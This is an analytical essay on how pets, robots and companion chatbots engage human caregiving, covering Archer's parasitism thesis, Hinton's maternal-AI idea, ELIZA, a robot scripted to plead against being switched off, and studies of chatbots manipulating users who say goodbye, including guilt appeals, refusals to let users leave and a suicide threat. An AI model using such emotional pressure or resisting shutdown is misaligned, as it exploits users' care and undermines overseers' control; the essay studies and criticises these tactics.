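The psychologist John Archer thinks pets get all this by exploiting their owners. In *Why Do People Love Their Pets* (1997), he observes that people's bonds with pets closely resemble their bonds with each other. Owners look after their pets, feel more secure with them, search for them when they go missing and mourn them. Among animals, bonds like these usually form between relatives, between parents raising young together, or between partners that both benefit. Natural selection should work against devoting so much to an animal of another species, so pet keeping needs an explanation.

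Archer sorts lasting relationships between species by who benefits. In mutualism both sides gain, in commensalism one side gains and the other loses nothing, and in social parasitism one side gains at the other's expense. Dogs and cats have clearly gained, because they have left far more descendants than their wild ancestors. The classification therefore depends on whether their owners gain, lose or are unaffected.

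Archer argues that pets leave their owners worse off, because owners could have spent the same money, time and affection on raising children or helping relatives. The loss would matter most to people with little to spare. Archer considers the health benefits of pets too minor to make up for this loss, and concludes that pets are social parasites.

The rest of the argument is about how an animal could do this without intending to. Infant-like looks attract people at first. Owners then keep finding the relationship rewarding, partly because they credit the animal with thoughts and feelings, and partly because it doesn't judge them. Archer cites a survey of American vets in which some owners said they would rather lose their spouse than their pet. In *Pet keeping*, Archer (2011) compares owners to the hosts of brood parasites and notes that environments can change faster than a species can adapt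 to them.

Archer's argument is weakest on whether pets reduce the number of surviving children their owners have. Suppose a group of pet owners would have had an average of 2.0 surviving children without their pets. If keeping pets reduces that to 1.9, the pets are parasites in Archer's sense. If the average stays at 2.0, they are commensals, and if it rises to 2.1, the relationship is mutualism. No one had measured this effect when Herzog (2014) reviewed the evidence in *Biology, Culture, and the Origins of Pet-Keeping*. Archer says that anyone who claims pets benefit their owners must show that owners leave more offspring than non-owners, but the claim that pets harm their owners needs the same kind of evidence.

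Comparing owners with non-owners would not show whether pets take the place of children, because people without children may get pets when they have time and money to spare. The same problem affects two correlations that the psychologist Steve Stewart-Williams describes. Americans in states with lower birth rates search online for cats more often, and the country's spending on pets has risen as its birth rate has fallen. Pets may be replacing children, or people who have fewer children for other reasons may have more money to spend on pets.

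An anthropologist who does not share Archer's view of pets provides better evidence of a cost. In Scientific American's *Dog and Cat ‘Moms’ and ‘Dads’ Really Are Parenting Their Pets*, the anthropologist describes interviews with 28 owners who had chosen pets over children. Other researchers have found that some people who are unsure about having children decide against it because a pet meets their need to nurture. A pet may reduce the number of children these people have, but it is unknown how common they are.

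### Do owners benefit?

On the mutual-benefit view, pets benefit people enough to make up for the food and care they receive. This is easiest to defend for working animals, such as a dog that guards the house or a cat that keeps mice out of the grain. For other pets, the usual argument is that they improve their owners' health. A 1980 study found that heart attack patients with pets were more likely to survive the following year, and later studies linked pets to lower blood pressure and less loneliness.

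Herzog found the research inconsistent. Some large surveys found more depression, insomnia and poor health among owners, and there was no evidence that owners live longer. Dogs also bite about 4.5 million Americans a year, and more than 85,000 are seriously hurt by tripping over their pets.

A pet might also help its owner find a partner. In one experiment, a handsome man asked 240 women at a shopping centre for their phone numbers. About 10% agreed when he was alone, and about 30% when he had a dog with him. However, getting more phone numbers does not show that dog owners have more children.

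Even if owners have fewer children, many would say they gain more from their pets than they lose. Archer measures costs and benefits by number of descendants, and few people choose a pet on that basis.

### Spillover from caring for children

On another view, pet keeping is a by-product of responses that evolved for other purposes. Stewart-Williams calls people's love of animals "spillover" from the psychology of caring for infants. As evidence, he points to the popularity of pictures of baby orangutans, even though orangutans did not evolve to appeal to people.

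This view and Archer's both trace the response to parental care, but Archer also claims that the response leaves owners with fewer descendants and that pets manipulate it. A by-product need not be harmful; men's nipples, for example, are a by-product of development and do men little harm. The Pekinese's flat face and the cat's readiness to call to people suggest that people's responses have shaped pets, whether or not those responses harm owners.

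The anthropologist in Scientific American instead traces pet keeping to shared childcare. Early humans helped raise each other's children, so people may have evolved a general need to nurture, which a pet can satisfy. In the anthropologist's online survey of 917 owners, those without children reported stronger attachment to their pets than parents did. This fits the proposal, but also the simpler explanation that people without children have more attention to give. Respondents were mostly women (85%), and because they volunteered, they may have been unusually fond of their animals.

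### Pet keeping as fashion

Herzog accepts that people have an inherited attraction to infant-like animals but thinks that pet keeping is largely a product of social learning. If inherited responses were enough to explain it, most societies should treat animals similarly. A survey of 60 societies found that people lived with dogs in 53 but regarded them as pets in only 22. People fed their dogs adequately and let them indoors in just seven societies, played with them in just three, and regularly beat them in 13.

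Tastes can also change much faster than genes. Herzog and colleagues analysed American Kennel Club records covering 52 million puppies. New registrations of Irish setters rose from 2,526 in 1961 to 61,549 in 1974, then fell to 7% of that peak by 1984. After Disney re-released *101 Dalmatians* in 1985, annual Dalmatian registrations rose from 8,170 to 42,816 in eight years. A model in which people simply copy each other's choices explains most of the smaller fluctuations.

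Buyers did not seem to choose the healthiest or best-behaved dogs. A breed's popularity was almost unrelated to its behaviour problems. More popular breeds tended to have more genetic disorders (a correlation of 0.58), though vets may simply have identified more disorders in the breeds they see most often.

This is strong evidence against any theory that a dog's face is enough to make people care for it. The fashion data are less of a problem for Archer than the survey of societies, because they show which dogs people buy, not how attached people become to them. Someone may buy a Dalmatian because of a film and still refuse to leave it behind in a flood ten years later. The cultural and evolutionary explanations are compatible if culture largely determines which animals people let into their homes and evolved responses have more effect once the animal lives there.

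### Who controls whom

People decide whether most pets breed, where they live and often when they die, whereas a reed warbler has no control over how cuckoos breed. Clive Wynne, who studies dogs at Arizona State University, told the Sun Journal that dogs owe their success entirely to human care. Their position would therefore be precarious if that care stopped.

People often stop caring for their pets. Heath and Linnabary cite an estimate that Americans put down 1.2 to 1.4 million unwanted cats and dogs a year, and note that people typically keep a pet for much less time than it lives. Animals in shelters can whine, purr and raise their eyebrows like other pets. If those signals gave them firm control over people, far fewer would be in shelters.

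People's tastes can also harm the animals they favour. Scottish Fold cats have folded ears that make their faces look round and kitten-like, but the cartilage defect that causes the folds can also cause painful joint disease. By Archer's measure, the breed succeeds as long as people keep breeding it, however much the cats suffer. A neutered pet may live in great comfort but fails by the same measure because it leaves no descendants.

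Pets therefore have real but limited influence over their owners. A cat can affect when its owner gets up, and a bond with a dog can affect whether its owner leaves before a hurricane. But owners set the terms of a pet's care and can change them.

Whether pets manipulate their owners in the biological sense depends on what counts as a loss to the owner. When a cat that has recently eaten wakes its owner for more, the cat gains food and the owner loses sleep, so that episode qualifies. Archer's broader claim remains unproven, because no one has shown that owners leave fewer descendants over the whole relationship. The ethical sense fits most pet keeping poorly, because owners know what kind of animal they have and can think about whether to keep it. It fits better when a pet's cry gets someone to do what they had decided, on reflection, not to do.

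### Hinton's mother and baby

The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has proposed using the same parental response to make AI safe. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he said that the only model we have of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one is "a mother being controlled by her baby". Rogelberg (2025) reports in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* that Hinton wants developers to give AI systems maternal instincts so that they will protect people even after the systems become more intelligent than us.

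Pets seem to be a second example, so "only" is too strong. But they are not fully independent of the first, because they rely partly on the response that evolved for babies. "Control" is also too strong a word in both cases. A baby can get its mother out of bed, but she decides where they live and what it eats, and she usually puts up with the crying because she wants the baby to thrive.

When a chatbot or robot appeals for care, the machine sends the signal and the person already has the caring response. Hinton's proposal reverses these roles, with people as the infants and the AI as the mother. Unlike a human mother, an AI system did not evolve to respond to infants, so its developers would have to create the response. Getting a model to write affectionate sentences is much easier than making sure it will act protectively when that conflicts with its other goals.

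Even if developers managed to build a protective response into an AI, it might misfire, as people's does with teddy bears. An AI trained to protect whatever shows signs of human need might come to favour something that shows those signs more strongly than people do.

Even if the response worked as intended, people might end up more like pets than children. A good mother expects her baby to grow up and make its own decisions, but people would stay less capable than the AI, which could keep them safe and comfortable while making every important decision for them.

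### Does care grow with knowledge?

Hinton expects that most caring AI systems would not want to get rid of their maternal instincts. Cats offer an encouraging comparison. People know far more than they did when cats first moved in with them, and they have used that knowledge to give cats vaccines, surgery and brain scans. People can care about a cat without mistaking it for a baby, and they have kept caring as they learned more about what cats are.

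The history is less steady than this suggests. According to Herzog, Egyptians kept cats as pets and worshipped them, but also bred millions to be killed and mummified. In Europe, people persecuted cats for about 300 years after the Catholic Church linked them with witchcraft in the 13th century. Their reputation began to recover only in the 18th century, so changing beliefs and fashions, as well as knowledge, have affected how people treat cats.

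It is also hard to judge how well cats are doing now. They probably live longer than wildcats, with more food and less danger. But people neuter them and often keep them indoors, in a tiny fraction of the space a wildcat would roam. People decide this by their own idea of a good life for a cat, and the cat has few ways to correct them.

Cats may also have been lucky. They caught mice without much training, so people had little reason to reshape them for work. Dogs could do many more jobs, and people bred them into far more extreme forms.

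Pigs and chickens have fared much worse than cats. They too are far more numerous than their wild ancestors, but people have mostly used their growing knowledge of these animals to raise more of them in less space. Knowledge has helped people get what they already wanted, which was healthy cats and cheap meat.

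## How simple machines elicit care

It is hard to know how much a cat understands about its owner. A simple machine's understanding is easier to judge, because someone wrote down the rules it follows. If people confide in such a machine or feel sorry for it, the reason can't be that it understands them.

### ELIZA

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote the program ELIZA in the 1960s. Many people consider it the first chatbot, though *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024) argues that Weizenbaum did not intend to build one and was more interested in how people interpret what they read. Users typed messages on a typewriter connected to a computer, and the program typed replies. Its best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist. The program had 411 lines of code, according to Software Heritage's *ELIZA*.

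*ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) describes the program of that name, which looks for keywords in the user's sentence and picks the highest-ranked one. It then uses that keyword's template to split the sentence and puts some of the pieces into a stock reply. The largest script at the time had about 50 keywords.

If a user types "I think my sister hates me", the program first swaps the pronouns, giving "you think your sister hates you". Both "I" and "my" are keywords, but "my" ranks higher. One of the templates for "my" matches "your" followed by a family word, so the program prints "Tell me more about your family". The next time that template matches, the program uses the next reply in its list, which for the same sentence would be "Who else in your family hates you".

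The program also stores part of the sentence for later. Suppose the user then types "Lately nothing seems to help". Because that contains no keyword, the program may attach a stock phrase to the stored words and print "Does that have anything to do with the fact that your sister hates you". This looks like a therapist remembering a remark and making a connection.

Weizenbaum had ELIZA play a therapist because a therapist can seem to know almost nothing about the world without seeming stupid. If a patient mentions a boat ride and the therapist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking. ELIZA's users made the same assumption, so they supplied most of the understanding themselves. The experimenters also told new users to imagine they were talking to a psychiatrist, which helped. The replies quickly got worse when users stopped acting like patients.

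Weizenbaum reported that some users were very hard to convince that his program was not human. His secretary knew it was a machine, having watched him work on it for a long time. Yet Weizenbaum (1967) recalled in *Contextual Understanding by Computers* that she asked to try it and, after typing a few sentences, asked him to leave the room. By 1976 he was writing of "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

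The secretary may have wanted privacy because Weizenbaum could read what she typed, just as people prefer to write a diary alone, so her request doesn't show that she was deluded. But after only a few replies from what she knew was a program, she was typing something personal enough to hide.

ELIZA prompted people to confide in it, so they were closer to seeking comfort than to giving it. Its DOCTOR script never expressed loneliness or fear. Other simple machines influence people by displaying needs of their own.

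### A toy that needs feeding

The Tamagotchi, which the Japanese company Bandai launched in 1996, is an egg-shaped toy with three buttons and a small screen that shows a cartoon pet. A clock inside the toy runs down the pet's food and happiness meters, and the toy beeps when they get low. The owner refills them by pressing buttons to feed the pet or play with it. If the owner neglects the pet for too long, the pet dies.

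Unlike a doll, which can stay in a cupboard until a child wants to play, the Tamagotchi needs attention on its own schedule, including during lessons and dinner. Each demand is easy to meet because it takes only a few seconds, but a child who has met dozens of them has raised a pet that they could lose. Although the pet's hunger is pretend, a child who ignores it will lose the pet and know that they were responsible.

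*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) notes that children were distressed when their Tamagotchis died. It also describes a gentler ending in which a well-kept Tamagotchi grows up, finds a partner and leaves. The child loses the pet either way, but Knox and colleagues suggest that a happy story about the loss might make it less upsetting. If so, the distress comes partly from what the child thinks has happened to the pet, which a designer can easily change by writing a different ending.

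A machine can also have this effect without anyone planning it. The Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, was made round so that it wouldn't get stuck in corners, and a manager told The Next Web (2018) that its makers did not have cuteness in mind. Owners find it endearing anyway. It bumps into furniture a few times before turning away, much like the clumsy movement that Lorenz added to the baby schema. The bumping is a cue because it is a by-product of how the robot navigates, while the chirp it makes when stuck is a signal because its designers included it to bring someone over.

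### The robot that asked to stay on

Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants...*, tested a more direct appeal. The researchers told 85 people, nearly all students, that they were helping to improve Nao, a small humanoid robot. Each person spent about ten minutes alone with it, planning a week's activities and answering questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. An experimenter in another room secretly chose the robot's replies from a script.

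The robot followed a sociable script with some participants, joking that it had once eaten a pizza as big as itself, and a businesslike script with the others, only confirming their answers. At the end, a voice over a loudspeaker told them they could switch the robot off if they liked. With about half of the participants, the robot then cried out "No! Please do not switch me off!" and said it was scared of the dark. It stayed silent with the rest.

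Of the 43 people who heard the objection, 13 left the robot on, compared with one of the 42 others. The difference was 28 percentage points, but with groups this small the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 13 to 43. The 14 people who left the robot on could give more than one reason. Eight felt sorry for it and six did not want to act against its will. Three said they had been free to choose, two were curious whether it would keep interacting, two were afraid of doing something wrong, and one was surprised.

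Most people switched it off despite the objection, but they took longer to do it, at 10.0 seconds on average compared with 4.7. Nearly all of the difference came from people who had had the businesslike conversation:

| Average time before trying to switch the robot off | Robot objected | Robot stayed silent |
|---|---|---|
| After the sociable conversation | 6.2 seconds | 5.1 seconds |
| After the businesslike conversation | 14.4 seconds | 4.3 seconds |

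Horstmann and colleagues had expected the sociable robot to be harder to switch off. They think the outburst confused people who had heard nothing emotional from the robot before. Hesitation times in that group also varied enormously, so a few very slow people may have raised the average a lot. People could hesitate out of pity, puzzlement or curiosity, so hesitation is a weaker measure than the decision whether to switch the robot off.

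The sociable conversation made people like the robot more, which in turn left them more stressed afterwards, but it didn't reliably change whether they switched the robot off. Liking a robot and doing as it asks seem to be partly separate, just as people can find a shelter cat cute without taking it home. People with very negative attitudes to robots took about the same time to switch it off whether or not it objected.

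These students lost nothing by leaving the robot on. In terms of the error-cost threshold for answering a cry, C was close to zero, so even a faint suspicion that the robot's fear was real could justify leaving it on. The experiment shows that a single scripted plea can change a free choice, but not that people would give up money or sleep in response to one. There was also some pressure to switch the robot off, because many participants took the loudspeaker's offer as a request to do so.

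### Feeling sorry and doing it anyway

Horstmann and colleagues also describe a 2007 experiment by Christoph Bartneck and others in which people played a cooperative game with a robot and then had to switch it off. Participants hesitated about three times as long if the robot had made intelligent and agreeable suggestions. The robot influenced them by being helpful and pleasant, without pleading.

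Direct instructions can overcome this reluctance. In another of Bartneck's studies, which copied Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, participants had to give a robot increasingly strong electric shocks when it made mistakes. They felt uncomfortable and showed compassion, but all of them went up to the maximum of 450 volts, compared with 40% in Milgram's corresponding experiment with a human victim. In a third study, everyone who was told to smash a small crawling robot with a hammer did so, and most giggled, perhaps from tension.

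Strangers can feel sympathy for a robot too. *I saw it on YouTube* recounts that after vandals destroyed hitchBOT, a hitchhiking robot, in 2015, thousands of people expressed sympathy online and some apologised to the robot. Posting sympathy takes even less effort than leaving a robot switched on. In all these cases, people's feelings about the machine changed their behaviour only when acting on them was easy.

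### A robot seal in dementia care

PARO, a robot that looks like a baby seal, prompts people to care for it. It has white fur, moves its head and flippers, and makes seal-like sounds when someone strokes or talks to it. Care homes use it to calm and engage people with dementia, and it may do them some good.

Wendy Moyle and colleagues (2017) ran one of the largest trials, with 415 residents of 28 Australian care homes. They randomly assigned each home to one of three conditions. In the first, residents spent 15 minutes alone with PARO three times a week for ten weeks. In the second, residents had the same sessions with a PARO whose robotic features were switched off, which made it an ordinary soft toy. In the third, homes continued their usual care.

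In video recordings, residents with the working PARO looked at it and talked more than those with the switched-off one, which was in effect a soft toy. They also showed more pleasure and less agitation than residents who had only their usual care. However, scores on a standard agitation questionnaire did not differ between the three groups, and the working robot was no better than the switched-off one at improving mood or agitation. PARO's movements and sounds therefore held people's attention, but much of its comfort may have come from having something soft to hold. This matters to care homes because PARO costs thousands of dollars, far more than a soft toy.

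### Why knowing it is a machine isn't enough

The students with Nao and Weizenbaum's secretary all knew that they were dealing with machines. In 1996, the media researchers Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass offered an explanation for why people still respond to machines socially. For nearly all of human history, anything that talked or took turns in a conversation was a person, so human brains evolved to respond socially to such behaviour without first checking whether it was genuine. As Reeves and Nass put it, "it is belief, not disbelief, that is automatic". Knowing that a machine has no feelings can only correct a social response that has already begun.

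Their research programme became known as Computers Are Social Actors. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) summarises its findings that people were polite to computers, applied gender stereotypes to them and favoured computers on their own team, even when they denied that computers deserved such treatment.

People tend to be kinder about someone's performance when that person asks them about it, and the best-known experiment tested whether they do the same for a computer. A computer taught students some facts, tested them, and praised its own teaching. The students then rated the computer's performance, either on the same computer or on an identical one next door. Those who used the same computer gave it an average score of 5.6 out of 10, compared with 4.5 from those who used the other one, but each group had only ten students.

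*The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) repeated the experiment with 132 people and found no difference between the groups, which both gave an average of 5.7. Heyselaar concludes that the effect may exist only while a technology is new. Few people in the early 1990s had seen a computer behave socially, whereas the participants in 2022 had grown up with computers.

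That conclusion goes a little beyond the result. If people had stopped being polite, one might expect both groups to score the computer near the original 4.5, but both scored it as highly as the original polite group had. Heyselaar suggests that both groups may have been polite because people now assume computers share data. The students in the two studies also came from different countries and decades, so their scores are hard to compare directly. The experiment used a computer that avoided the word "I" and showed no emotion, so its results are a poor guide to how people respond to a robot that says it is frightened.

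Other studies also suggest that knowing one is dealing with a machine matters more than Reeves and Nass thought. In *Media Inequality*, people had a typed conversation with a computer that gave scripted replies. Those who believed they were talking to a person in the next room did much more to build a relationship than those who knew it was a program. *One size fits all* found that people were less considerate towards robots than towards humans, and cites evidence that they also cooperate less with robots. In *Social Psychology and Human-Robot Interaction*, Irfan, Kennedy and colleagues (2018) repeatedly failed to show that a robot's presence affects how people perform, as another person's presence can.

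Knowing that something is a machine therefore seems to weaken the social response without removing it. How much remains probably depends on the cues the machine gives. People who are used to computers may have almost no social response to a plain screen of text, while a cry of fear from a robot with a face changed the behavior of nearly a third of students.

Repetition weakens the response too. Heyselaar describes a study in which people talked to a chatbot for three weeks and found it less likeable and less believable each time. In research on robot tutors, children at first learned more from the robot than from ordinary teaching, but the advantage had shrunk after three weeks. A cat can keep a tired owner's attention by changing its call, but a machine with a fixed script repeats itself, and its owner gets used to it or stops using it. Horstmann and colleagues tested the robot's plea only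 once on each person, so we can't tell from their experiment how many would have left the robot on at the tenth request.

### Is a cute robot a trick?

Companies that sell home robots often make them look like small animals or children. In *Cuteness as a "Dark Pattern" in Home Robots* (2019), the design researchers Cherie Lacey and Catherine Caudwell argue that this is manipulative. A dark pattern is a design that steers users into choices that serve the company, such as a hidden button for cancelling a subscription. Lacey and Caudwell argue that cuteness gives users an immediate reward that distracts them from long-term consequences, leaves them less able to consciously decide how to deal with the robot, and draws out emotions that the company can record as data.

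*Super cute home robots are coming*, an article in The Conversation, mainly raises concerns about privacy. The robots it describes have cameras, connect to the internet and recognise the family's faces and voices. A family might refuse to put a plain security camera in the living room but welcome the same camera inside a robot with big eyes.

The obvious reply is that people know what they are buying. People who pay for a cute robot want to find it cute, just as people who go to a sad film want to cry. Nobody has deceived them, and removing the cuteness would only spoil their fun. This is a good defence of the pleasure itself, because manipulation in the ethical sense bypasses a person's judgement, and a response that someone has knowingly chosen to enjoy hardly does that.

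The reply that people agree to be charmed is less convincing when the robot has a camera. They may not have agreed to be recorded, and Lacey and Caudwell argue that being charmed makes people think less about recording. Researchers could test this by offering people the same robot in a cute or a plain casing, with the same privacy notice, and comparing how many let it into the bedroom or leave its camera on. Equal numbers would be evidence against the claim. The reply is also weaker for people who can't easily keep in mind that the robot is a machine, including some people with dementia and very young children.

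### Toys that talk back

Toy makers have started to combine a cute body with a language model, the kind of program behind companion chatbots. Curio sells soft toys of this kind for children as young as three, according to Knox and colleagues. Unlike a Tamagotchi, which can only beep, these toys can answer a child by name and say they missed the child.

The consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund tested several AI toys for its *Trouble in Toyland 2025* report and found that some acted dismayed when the user said it was time to go. This is much like Nao's appeal to the students, except that a child may use these toys every day.

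Knox and colleagues hypothesize that one potentially harmful trait of AI companions is their tendency to make people feel protective. The toys are too new for anyone to know their long-term effects. The toys' appeal may fade within weeks, as the robot tutors' advantage did, or it may last longer because a language model can keep producing new things to say. An adult who keeps a pleading robot company for another minute loses very little, but a three-year-old who thinks the bear will be sad may find it hard to stop playing and go to bed.

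## How companion chatbots engage caregiving and attachment

Talking soft toys are new, but many children already talk to AI on a screen. *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports a survey by the non-profit Common Sense Media in which nearly half of American children aged 9 to 12 had used an AI chatbot or companion. That figure includes children who only wanted homework help, so it is a poor measure of how many treat a chatbot as a friend.

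Gallup and the Boston Children's Digital Wellness Lab surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries online about AI companionship. Gault (2026) reports in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* that 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. In most countries, people with an AI companion were more likely to rate the quality of the relationship as medium than as high or low. Nearly half of companion users in Australia rated it high, compared with 12% in Poland.

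About 93% of the young people had at least one strong friendship in person. Even if all the others used an AI companion, about four in five companion users would still have had such a friendship. Those who used AI as a friend were lonelier on average. Gallup could not tell whether loneliness had led them to AI, AI had made them lonelier, or something else explained both.

User numbers for chatbots are hard to compare because a count may include people who tried a product only once. De Freitas lists 28 million active users for Character.AI, 2.5 million users for Replika and more than 660 million for the Chinese chatbot XiaoIce. General assistants such as ChatGPT also have huge numbers of users, but most people don't use them for company. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations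 in which only 1.9% of messages discussed relationships or personal reflection.

A user can go from seeking comfort to giving it within a single exchange. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) describes a young man who told his ChatGPT-based AI partner that he was tired of studying and asked how it was. It replied that his tiredness made it wonder whether he would stop talking to it once he was busy or his life improved. He immediately asked what was worrying it. His first message came from the attachment system and his second from the caregiving system. Researchers have much better evidence about how chatbots engage attachment than about how they engage caregiving.

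### How chatbots answer a goodbye

A company that earns money from engagement has the most to gain from an appeal for care when a user is about to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) studied that moment in commercial apps and in experiments.

The researchers first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots, since users can simply close the app. They searched conversations for 60 common farewells, including abbreviations such as "gtg". A farewell appeared in 23.2% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, in 11.5% of 20,810 conversations with Flourish, a wellness app, and in 11.8% of 2,198 conversations from an earlier experiment. Among very long conversations, the share could exceed 50%. The researchers think more engaged users are more likely to say goodbye, but the higher share could also arise because they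 searched whole conversations, and longer ones have more places where a farewell might appear.

Next they audited six of the most popular companion apps. A language model, GPT-4o, played the user. It exchanged four messages with the chatbot and then sent a goodbye from a preset list. The researchers did this 200 times for each app, and two of them judged whether each reply used emotional manipulation to keep the user in the conversation.

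| App | Replies that used emotional manipulation |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

Leaving out Flourish, the average was 37.4%. The most common tactic, in about a third of the manipulative replies, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. About 21% implied that the chatbot would suffer if the user left, 20% pressed the user to answer a question, and 16% hinted at something the user would miss. Another 13% described physically holding the user back or refused to let them go, and 3% carried on as if the user had not said goodbye. (Some replies used more than one tactic.)

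The clearest caregiving appeals are replies in which the chatbot seemed to suffer, and these made up only about 8% of all replies from the five apps. The 37.4% figure also includes remarks like "You're leaving already?", which a friend might make without manipulating anyone in the ethical sense.

Flourish also runs on a language model, so the technology doesn't make these replies unavoidable. It belongs to a public benefit corporation, a company committed to a social purpose as well as to profit. Unlike the other five, it sold no premium extras at the time. Either difference might explain why it let users leave, but one app isn't enough to tell which matters. Users write the characters on Character.ai, and some users want a possessive boyfriend, so some replies may also reflect the role a chatbot was playing more than any decision by the company.

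### Do these replies keep people talking?

To test whether the replies work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, a chatbot they had built on GPT-4. Each person then had to send a goodbye and received one of six fixed replies, five of which copied tactics from the audit. They could then press a button to leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Average time before leaving | Average number of further messages |
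|---|---|---|
| Wished the user a calm and peaceful day | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Said it had one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Grabbed the user's arm and refused to let them go | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Complained that it had not had an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Protested that the user was leaving so soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Said it existed only for the user and needed them to stay | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

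All five appeals kept people longer than the polite farewell did. The hint about one more thing produced about 16 times as many messages, partly because hardly anyone replied to the polite farewell. The hint kept people for an extra 82 seconds, and the plea of need kept them for an extra 26. These appeals had a real effect on attention, but not nearly enough to give the chatbot leverage over people.

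The choice of comparison probably made the effect look larger, because "Goodbye and take care" closes a conversation while all five appeals invite an answer. Some people would probably also have answered if Jessie had asked what they were doing that evening, a question that puts no pressure on anyone to stay.

The opening appeal required no intelligence. Everyone in a group received the same sentence, so a scripted program could have sent it, just as Nao's operator used a scripted plea. Keeping people in the conversation for several more messages is harder, and Jessie relied on GPT-4 to do it.

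### Curiosity and anger, but not guilt

After the conversation, participants rated how much curiosity, anger, guilt and interest in continuing for fun they had felt when they saw Jessie's reply. The researchers used these ratings in a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through a particular feeling. If a reply makes people more curious, and the more curious people stay longer, curiosity may explain some of the extra time.

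Curiosity explained part of the effect when Jessie hinted at having more to say. It worked in the opposite direction when Jessie pleaded need, which the researchers read as a sign that neediness put people off. Anger helped explain the extra messages and words in all five groups, but not the extra time, perhaps because angry people sent a quick retort and left. Enjoyment and guilt explained none of the effect.

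The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that had continued, 50 for each appeal. In 75% of them, people repeated that they were leaving. About 43% of people replied politely, 31% were curious and 15% reacted negatively. When the chatbot pleaded that it needed them, more than half were polite, and one person told it to take care of itself. But 21% pushed back, including one who wrote, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol".

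Politeness may therefore explain some of the effect, as the older finding that people can be polite to computers would suggest. The mediation analysis could not detect this because the ratings did not cover politeness. Another weakness is that people rated their feelings only after the conversation, so what happened after Jessie's reply could have coloured their memory of it.

De Freitas later built on this work and theorized that when a chatbot simulates distress, it engages the user's caregiving system as well as the attachment system. A user who leaves would then give up a source of comfort and also abandon someone who seems to be in need. De Freitas calls this caregiving-system capture and cites the farewell study as direct evidence for it.

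The idea is plausible, but these experiments do not yet support it. Guilt did not explain any of the effect, and the most direct appeal for care was the least effective of the five. The most effective replies worked by withholding information or provoking people, and neither tactic depends on the person caring about the chatbot.

The experiments don't refute the hypothesis either. Guilt is only one part of caregiving, and the researchers did not ask whether people felt sorry for Jessie or wanted to comfort it. Participants had known Jessie for only 15 minutes. In Topolski and colleagues' hypothetical bus accident, people were much more willing to save their own pet than someone else's, and Jessie was more like someone else's pet. De Freitas predicts that appeals for care will work better on users who are more attached, which a single conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot can't test.

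A follow-up experiment with 1,160 people varied the length of the conversation, and the hint about one more thing worked as well after 5 minutes as after 15. It made people more curious (68 on a 100-point scale, compared with about 51 after a neutral farewell) without making them expect more enjoyment. This shows that arousing curiosity takes very little acquaintance. The experiment doesn't show whether the same is true of caregiving, because the researchers did not repeat the plea of need, and ten extra minutes is too little time to build much of a relationship.

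In a final experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange from an imaginary app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it. The average was 46 out of 100 after a neutral farewell, 70 after the plea of need and 74 after the chatbot refused to let the user go. It was 43 after the hint about one more thing, even though readers recognised it as more manipulative than the neutral farewell. An exaggerated plea can therefore repel people who have no bond with the chatbot, much as cuckoo calls reduced feeding by swallows.

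### Companions that ask for reassurance

People who have used a chatbot for months report guilt. Knox and colleagues cite research on Replika users who felt guilt and shame about "abandoning" a companion by deleting their account or leaving it idle. Some companions made this worse by describing themselves as hurt or afraid. One user wrote on Reddit that they knew their companion was a program, but had realised that its existence depended on their conversations and wanted to be sure it would be all right without them. This worry had kept the user away from the chatbot for about a day, so guilt doesn't always make people use a companion more.

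Chen and Hiniker give the most detailed account of companions asking for care. They interviewed 16 people who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI between the ages of 18 and 25, and 13 of them also shared excerpts from their chats. Some used companion apps, and others used general assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude.

One woman's chatbot companion kept asking whether she really loved him or was only there because he met some need of hers. She swore she loved him, but he said he didn't believe her. She came to think that he could feel alive only while they were talking, and so might need company more than she did. Another woman decided to delete Replika after an exam, when she no longer needed its support, but their farewell conversation made her wonder whether she should.

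In the most extreme case, a companion on Character.AI threatened suicide when a woman tried to break up with it. A user of the site had based the character on a mentally ill man from a book. The woman knew the character wasn't real but was frightened anyway. She did not go back to the companion, and the threat left her scared of trying another AI relationship.

Another participant's companion would get angry and block her, and she had to win him back. The app gave her a limited number of free messages a day. She used them up quickly during arguments and then had to pay for more. This is closer to leverage than a few extra seconds of chat, because her wish to repair the relationship could cost her money.

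Chen and Hiniker conclude that the companions were designed to hold on to their users. Their evidence shows what the chatbots wrote and how users felt about it, but not what the companies intended. With only 16 participants, the study also can't show how common these messages and reactions are. A few participants had posted publicly about their relationships and may be unusually devoted, and participants chose which parts of their chats to share. Six of the 16 relationships had already ended, so the companions did not always keep their users.

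### Staying close

Researchers look for four signs of attachment: people try to stay close to the other party, feel distress at separation, turn to it for comfort (a safe haven), and draw enough security from it to explore and pursue goals elsewhere (a secure base). De Freitas argues that users show all four with AI companions, though the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

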